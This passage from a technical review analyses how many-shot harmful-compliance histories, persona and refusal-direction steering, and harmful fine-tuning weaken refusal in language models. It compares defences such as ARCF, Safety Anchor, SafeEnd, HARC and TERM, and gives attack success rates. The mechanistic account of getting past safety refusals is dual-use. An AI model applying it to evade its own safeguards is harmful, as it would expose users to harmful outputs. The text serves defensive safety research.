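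The persona vector turned some refusals into harmful answers, but in Llama, 56.2% of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers describe these replies as typically incoherent or off topic. The vector reduced refusals less in Qwen2.5-7B, where the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

It's also unclear how much this direction relates to identity. The instructions used to find it contrast answering with withholding, so it may just represent willingness to answer. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and Zhong and Li argue that such small values rule out direct cancellation. But a large shift along this direction can still move a state substantially against refusal, and the correlation found by Li and colleagues is a reason not to dismiss such overlaps.

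The result suggests how a shared drift could plausibly affect replies to harmful requests but not benign ones. Under persona steering, both models still answered all 50 benign test requests coherently, but they refused harmful requests much less often. A conversation history in which the assistant always complies might also move benign and harmful inputs in a similar direction, with the change visible only in replies to harmful requests. Zhong and Li did not use such a history, so this remains a hypothesis.

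### What happens when the model reasons first

In a reasoning model, the reasoning trace can strengthen or counteract a shift before the answer begins. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. The researchers steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to its trace. The table gives the results for the steering direction taken from the end of the request.

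| Steering during the answer | Reasoning trace | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Compliance was similar, at 43%, when the researchers took the direction from the end of the trace and kept the original trace fixed. The original trace, written without steering, therefore seems to have protected the model. Steering was much more effective when it was also applied while the model wrote the trace. The steered trace led to compliance in nearly half the cases even after the researchers stopped editing the hidden states.

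The 70% figure needs some caution because Yang and colleagues don't report a run with neither steering nor a trace. Removing the trace takes a reasoning model out of its usual format and might weaken refusal by itself. The results also come from one model, and the researchers didn't test which parts of the trace affected the answer.

Zhou and colleagues measured hidden states before the trace began, but their models then wrote a new trace with the harmful history still in context. This setup is closer to the condition with 94% compliance than to the one with a fixed trace. A shift too weak to change the answer directly could still change the reasoning, and through it the answer. The reasoning could also counteract the shift, which would fit the mismatch between the frozen probes and DSQwen2-14B's answers.

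Researchers could separate these effects by swapping reasoning traces between conditions. They could take a trace written after the harmful history and insert it after the same request without that history, then do the reverse. If the answer depended mostly on which trace was used, the shift at the end of the prompt would matter mainly through the reasoning it produced.

### Subtracting the common shift during an attack

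None of the studies discussed so far, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, reports subtracting the common shift during an in-context attack. Kwon's patching experiments restored refusals under prefill attacks, which leave the prompt's last-token state unchanged. For a counter-aligned history, a researcher could estimate the average drift of the two classes on one set of prompts and remove it from another:

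$$h'(C,x) = h(C,x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_b + \Delta_h)$$

Suppose that along the refusal direction, the history moves the benign mean from −2 to −6 and the harmful mean from 4 to −2, and that the model refuses above 0. The common shift is the average of the two changes, −5. Subtracting it gives means of −1 and 3, which puts the average harmful prompt back on the refusal side, although the gap between the means is still 4. Undoing only the class-specific shift would give means of −7 and −1. This would restore the original gap of 6 but leave the average harmful prompt on the benign side.

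These corrections would help show whether refusal fails because both classes move past a fixed threshold or because they become harder to tell apart. Adding the common shift to prompts without a history would test whether it can cause the failure by itself. Both tests would need random vectors of equal length as controls, and benign requests to check for over-refusal.

A correction at one layer might fail even if the common shift were the cause, because later layers can attend to the harmful history again and rebuild the shift. A reasoning model can rebuild it at every token of its trace. The researcher would need to correct several layers and keep correcting them while the model reasons and answers.

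## What successful repairs do to the shift

Measuring hidden states with a repair in place can indirectly show which part of the drift mattered, because a repair that restores refusal must change something the attack depended on. Training against counter-aligned histories can make a model almost immune to them, but its hidden states still shift when it reads one. Another repair restores refusal without changing the hidden states of the harmful request.

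### Training on counter-aligned histories

Zhou and colleagues trained three reasoning models with counter-aligned histories, a method they call ARCF. The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign prompts of a kind that models often refuse, and half of the prompts followed four counter-aligned exchanges. This half trained the models to refuse harmful requests after a history of compliance and to answer benign ones after a history of refusals.

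The researchers combined these histories with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored above their average. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. The table gives percentages for DSQwen2-14B after 16 counter-aligned exchanges.

| Training | Safe reasoning, harmful requests | Safe answers, harmful requests | Benign requests answered |
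|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.50 | 60.8 |
| Supervised | 5.50 | 10.75 | 73.8 |
| Supervised, with histories | 16.00 | 56.75 | 92.2 |
| GRPO | 8.50 | 19.50 | 62.2 |
| GRPO, with histories | 98.50 | 99.75 | 86.8 |
| Supervised, harmful prompts only | 6.00 | 13.50 | 44.4 |
| Same, with histories | 94.50 | 100.00 | 39.2 |

GRPO with histories almost eliminated unsafe answers and reduced over-refusal. Supervised fine-tuning with histories was better on benign requests, but the resulting model still gave unsafe answers to 43.25% of harmful ones. Its reasoning also remained mostly unsafe, so at least 40.75% of its replies to harmful requests reached a safe answer after unsafe reasoning.

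Training only on harmful prompts, with histories included, made every answer to a harmful request safe, but the model answered fewer benign requests than before training. General caution can't explain its resistance to the attack, because the version trained without histories was about as cautious on ordinary benign requests, yet only 13.50% of its answers were safe under attack.

The histories mattered less for answer safety in the two smaller models. GRPO without them raised safe answers under attack from 36.75% to 86.00% in DSLLaMA3-8B and from 11.00% to 88.75% in DSQwen3-8B. This weakens the claim that the attack works because such histories are rare in training, since these models learned to resist it without seeing any. But only 11.75% and 13.50% of their reasoning traces were safe. Adding histories mainly improved the reasoning, raising those figures to 56.75% and 92.50%.

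In DSQwen3-8B, GRPO with two-exchange histories produced 82.25% safe answers under the 16-shot attack, slightly fewer than GRPO with no histories. Four exchanges were enough to raise this to 97.50%, and eight raised it to 99.25%.

If training paired histories with requests as the attack does, which the description of ARCF implies, a history of compliance always came before a request the model should refuse, and a history of refusals always came before one it should answer. A model could then do well on these prompts through a shortcut, doing the opposite of what the history showed. This shortcut would also work on the tests under attack, which used the same pairing. Half the training prompts had no history, so the model still had to recognise harmful requests in those.

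A better test, which Zhou and colleagues don't report, would put a history of compliance before benign requests and check whether the trained model still answers them.

Much of the benefit also seems specific to this kind of attack. Against H-CoT, which adds misleading reasoning to the request, the histories raised DSQwen2-14B's share of safe answers only from 26% to 38% under GRPO.

### More parallel shifts and a partly restored boundary

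Zhou and colleagues repeated their PCA plots after training with GRPO and histories. Benign and harmful prompts still drifted in broadly the same direction when a history of harmful compliance came before them. But their paths were more parallel than before training, and the two classes stayed further apart instead of converging.

If the plots are accurate, the repair mainly reduced the class-specific shift, $\Delta_h - \Delta_b$, and left much of the common shift in place. The trained model's plots would then resemble those for the baseline attacks that failed.

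Like the earlier plots, these have no measured lengths for the shifts, so it is unknown whether training also made the shifts smaller. Zhou and colleagues also show no plots for GRPO without histories. Those plots would be especially useful for the two smaller models, where GRPO alone restored most safe answers. If benign and harmful prompts still converged under attack in those models, convergence couldn't be what made the answers unsafe.

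The frozen probes' accuracy recovered less than the model's behaviour did. Before training, the probes misclassified nearly every attacked harmful prompt in most layers of DSQwen2-14B. After ARCF, they classified more than half correctly in many middle and later layers, especially with 4 shots. Accuracy still dropped in the early layers and was unstable with 16 shots. The probes continued to classify almost all benign prompts correctly.

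Zhou and colleagues don't say which trained version they probed, and they name GRPO only for the PCA plots. This partial recovery therefore may not come from the version trained using GRPO with histories, which gave 99.75% safe answers. If they probed the supervised version, which gave 56.75% safe answers, a partial recovery is about what we would expect.

If the probed model was the GRPO version, many harmful prompts must have been on the benign side of the probe's boundary even though the model answered them safely. Suppose a probe at some layer classified 60% of attacked harmful prompts correctly. Since 99.75% of the answers were safe, the model must have safely answered at least 39.75% of the prompts despite the probe misclassifying them. Crossing the boundary would then not be enough to cause an unsafe answer.

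This would fit the parallel shifts in the plots. In the earlier probe-score example, if both classes shifted by −2 instead of −3, the frozen probe would be correct on half the harmful prompts, and the classes would be as separable as before.

To refuse correctly in this situation, a model would need a threshold that moves with the context. A model can do this because its later layers can attend to both the request and the history, whereas a frozen probe takes only one hidden state as input.

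The boundary also changed between the two experiments. The researchers appear to have fitted new probes to the trained model's clean hidden states, so the distances before and after training are measured from different boundaries.

### A small drift can be unsafe

If a repaired model can still drift, limiting the size of the drift may not be the right goal for a defence. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits during harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker changes a model's weights by training it on harmful examples.

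The researchers trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its internal representations could move from those of the original model. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed at about 35 units, but the share of harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%. Training on benign tasks moved the representations further, so the size of the drift was a poor guide to safety.

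Limiting changes to the weights failed in the same way. The distance between the new and original weights was 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but harmful replies increased from 8% to 73%.

A limit on how far representations can shift does not restrict the direction of the shift, which matters more here than its size, as it did for steering vectors. Training can keep changing the direction within the permitted distance until the shift produces harmful answers.

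Lu and colleagues then tried holding particular hidden states in place. They chose a few harmful prompts as anchors and penalised the model in training if the anchors' last-token states moved from their original positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked only at the final layer, where the rate of harmful replies fell to 5.8%. The rate stayed at 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9% with it at layer 30. Later layers could apparently learn to produce harmful answers despite the restriction on an earlier one.

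A single anchor reduced harmful replies from 67.8% to about 6%. The final-layer states of other harmful prompts lay close to the anchor, while those of benign prompts were much further away, which probably explains why the protection spread to other harmful requests.

These results concern changes to the weights, and Lu and colleagues say their method doesn't directly address jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged. The results still give reason not to judge a repair by how far representations appear to move on a plot. They also show why a measurement at one middle layer can look reassuring even when the model gives harmful answers.

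### A refusal placed after the harmful request

SafeEnd, the defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, requires no training. It adds one fixed example after the user's request, consisting of a different harmful request and a refusal. This reduced the average success rate of four attacks on two sets of harmful requests from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.

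The example's position made a large difference. The table gives attack success on HarmBench for Llama-3.1-8B. The many-shot attack used 32 shots, and Crescendo is the multi-turn attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the context | 42.5% | 55.8% |
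| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues explain the defence as two opposing drifts. In their account, the attack moves the harmful request's hidden state in one direction, and the refusal example moves it back:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

For the hidden states of the request itself, this can't be right. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a refusal example $S$ placed after request $x$ has no effect on any token $t$ in the request:

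$$h_t(C, x, S) = h_t(C, x)$$

The example does change the state from which the reply begins, because the reply now follows a token at the end of the example. An opposing drift could exist in that state, but Chen and colleagues don't report any hidden states with the defence in place.

The placement results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison to fine-tuning. Its formula adds up the effects of the examples, and a sum doesn't depend on order, so a refusal at the start should work as well as one at the end. A more exact account of fine-tuning could give later examples more influence, but the difference between 58.0% and 4.2% would have to come from terms the formula leaves out.

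If the harmful examples all have similar effects, one refusal would need an effect 32 times as strong as each of them to cancel 32 shots, and 256 times as strong to cancel 256. Yet SafeEnd kept attack success on Llama-3.1-8B at about 4% or less throughout this range. Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal produces an unusually large update, but they don't measure its size.

Recency is a simpler explanation. The refusal is the last thing the model reads before replying, and a model that gives more weight to recent text would be more likely to refuse again. This fits the steady improvement as the example moves from the start to the end. It could also explain why another defence, which inserted ten safety examples into the prompt, reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks only to 55.0%.

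SafeEnd also puts another request, already answered, after the user's harmful one. The model might continue the refusal or ignore the original request, and the safety classifier would count either response as a successful defence.

With SafeEnd, Llama-3.1-8B evidently still answers the original request when it is benign, rather than always ignoring it. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusal rate on the benign requests in XSTest rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

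The model may therefore copy the refusal only when the original request resembles the one in the example. That would be ordinary in-context learning from a recent, relevant example, and it would explain both the low attack success and the small effect on benign requests. But the benign tests don't appear to include a harmful history, so it is unknown how selective SafeEnd is when the model is under attack.

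Chen and colleagues did not test the most informative position for the refusal example, between the history and the request. The refusal would still be recent there, but the harmful request would remain last and its hidden states could change. If the defence worked equally well there, changing the final request couldn't be essential. If it failed, SafeEnd's success would depend on placing the example after the request. Putting a harmless exchange after the request would also show how much of the effect comes from the refusal itself.

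### Training the harm and refusal signals together

Chua and colleagues designed HARC to counter jailbreaks that suppress the harm signal or the refusal signal separately. It trains the model to produce both signals for harmful prompts and neither for benign ones.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the similarity between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. With a target strength $m$, the penalties for harmful and benign prompts are

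$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_b = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose $m = 0.5$ and a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of 0.1. The harm signal already exceeds $m$, so the whole penalty of 0.4 comes from the weak refusal signal, which training then strengthens. HARC applies a similar penalty to the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original behaviour on benign ones.

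The formula only requires both signals to be strong on the same prompts, and doesn't directly make one depend on the other. But after training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the layers HARC targeted and the layers after them.

The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B with those of supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The first three rows give attack success, and the last gives refusals of benign requests.

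| | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Average of four attacks | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Benign requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, HARC lowered average attack success from 63.2% to 13.3%.

HARC changed the hidden states most for the attacks it stopped best. Prompts with repeated rewording moved into the region of ordinary harmful prompts, while requests disguised as code stayed near the benign ones. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing signal, and that the disguised requests produced almost no signal to strengthen.

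This pattern supports a link between the signals and refusal, but supervised fine-tuning stopped repeated rewording just as well without the added penalties. Chua and colleagues don't plot the fine-tuned model's hidden states, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning moved the prompts in the same way. HARC's advantage in avoiding over-refusal is clearer, but some of it may come from the extra training to preserve behaviour on benign prompts, which the supervised version lacked.

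HARC produces a class-specific change by design, whereas ARCF appears to leave a common shift in place. Chua and colleagues didn't test many-shot histories, so the two methods haven't been tested against the same attack. HARC would probably help most if such a history suppressed refusal but left the harm signal at the end of the request intact. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC's protection.

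### Opposite shifts during the reply

The defence in *TERM* acts while the model writes its reply and uses no refusal direction chosen in advance. It changes how much one layer contributes to the hidden state:

$$\tilde h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \omega\,(h^{l} - h^{l-1}), \qquad -1 \le \omega \le 1$$

The layer works normally when $\omega = 1$ and contributes nothing when $\omega = 0$. A negative $\omega$ reverses its contribution. TERM sets $\omega$ based on how widely the model spreads its attention. If attention becomes and stays more spread out than it was near the end of the prompt, $\omega$ falls.

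On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM raised the average share of attacks that failed from 38.14% to 97.00% across seven types of jailbreak. The average refusal rate on two sets of benign requests fell from 5.60% to 1.43%. Reversing the layer's contribution was essential, because only 41.71% of attacks failed when the researchers didn't let $\omega$ go below zero. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the share of attacks that failed rose from 66.71% to 68.43%.

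The researchers then compared hidden states with and without TERM along a refusal direction calculated only for the analysis. With TERM, harmful prompts moved towards refusal, while benign prompts from XSTest moved away from it. Both movements appeared at the layer TERM changed, in the next few layers and at the final layer. TERM can therefore widen the gap between the classes along the refusal direction, which a shift shared by both classes can't do.

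In this analysis, all of the harmful prompts but none of the benign ones contained optimised suffixes, which are strings of text that an algorithm had found to weaken refusal. The opposite movements may therefore reflect the suffixes rather than the harmful content. Adding similar suffixes to benign prompts would help separate the two effects.

It is also unclear whether TERM would respond to a counter-aligned history. TERM measures how attention changes from a baseline taken near the end of the prompt, when the history may already have affected the model. If attention is already unusual at that point and stays the same during the reply, TERM has no change to detect. The researchers leave multi-turn attacks to future work.
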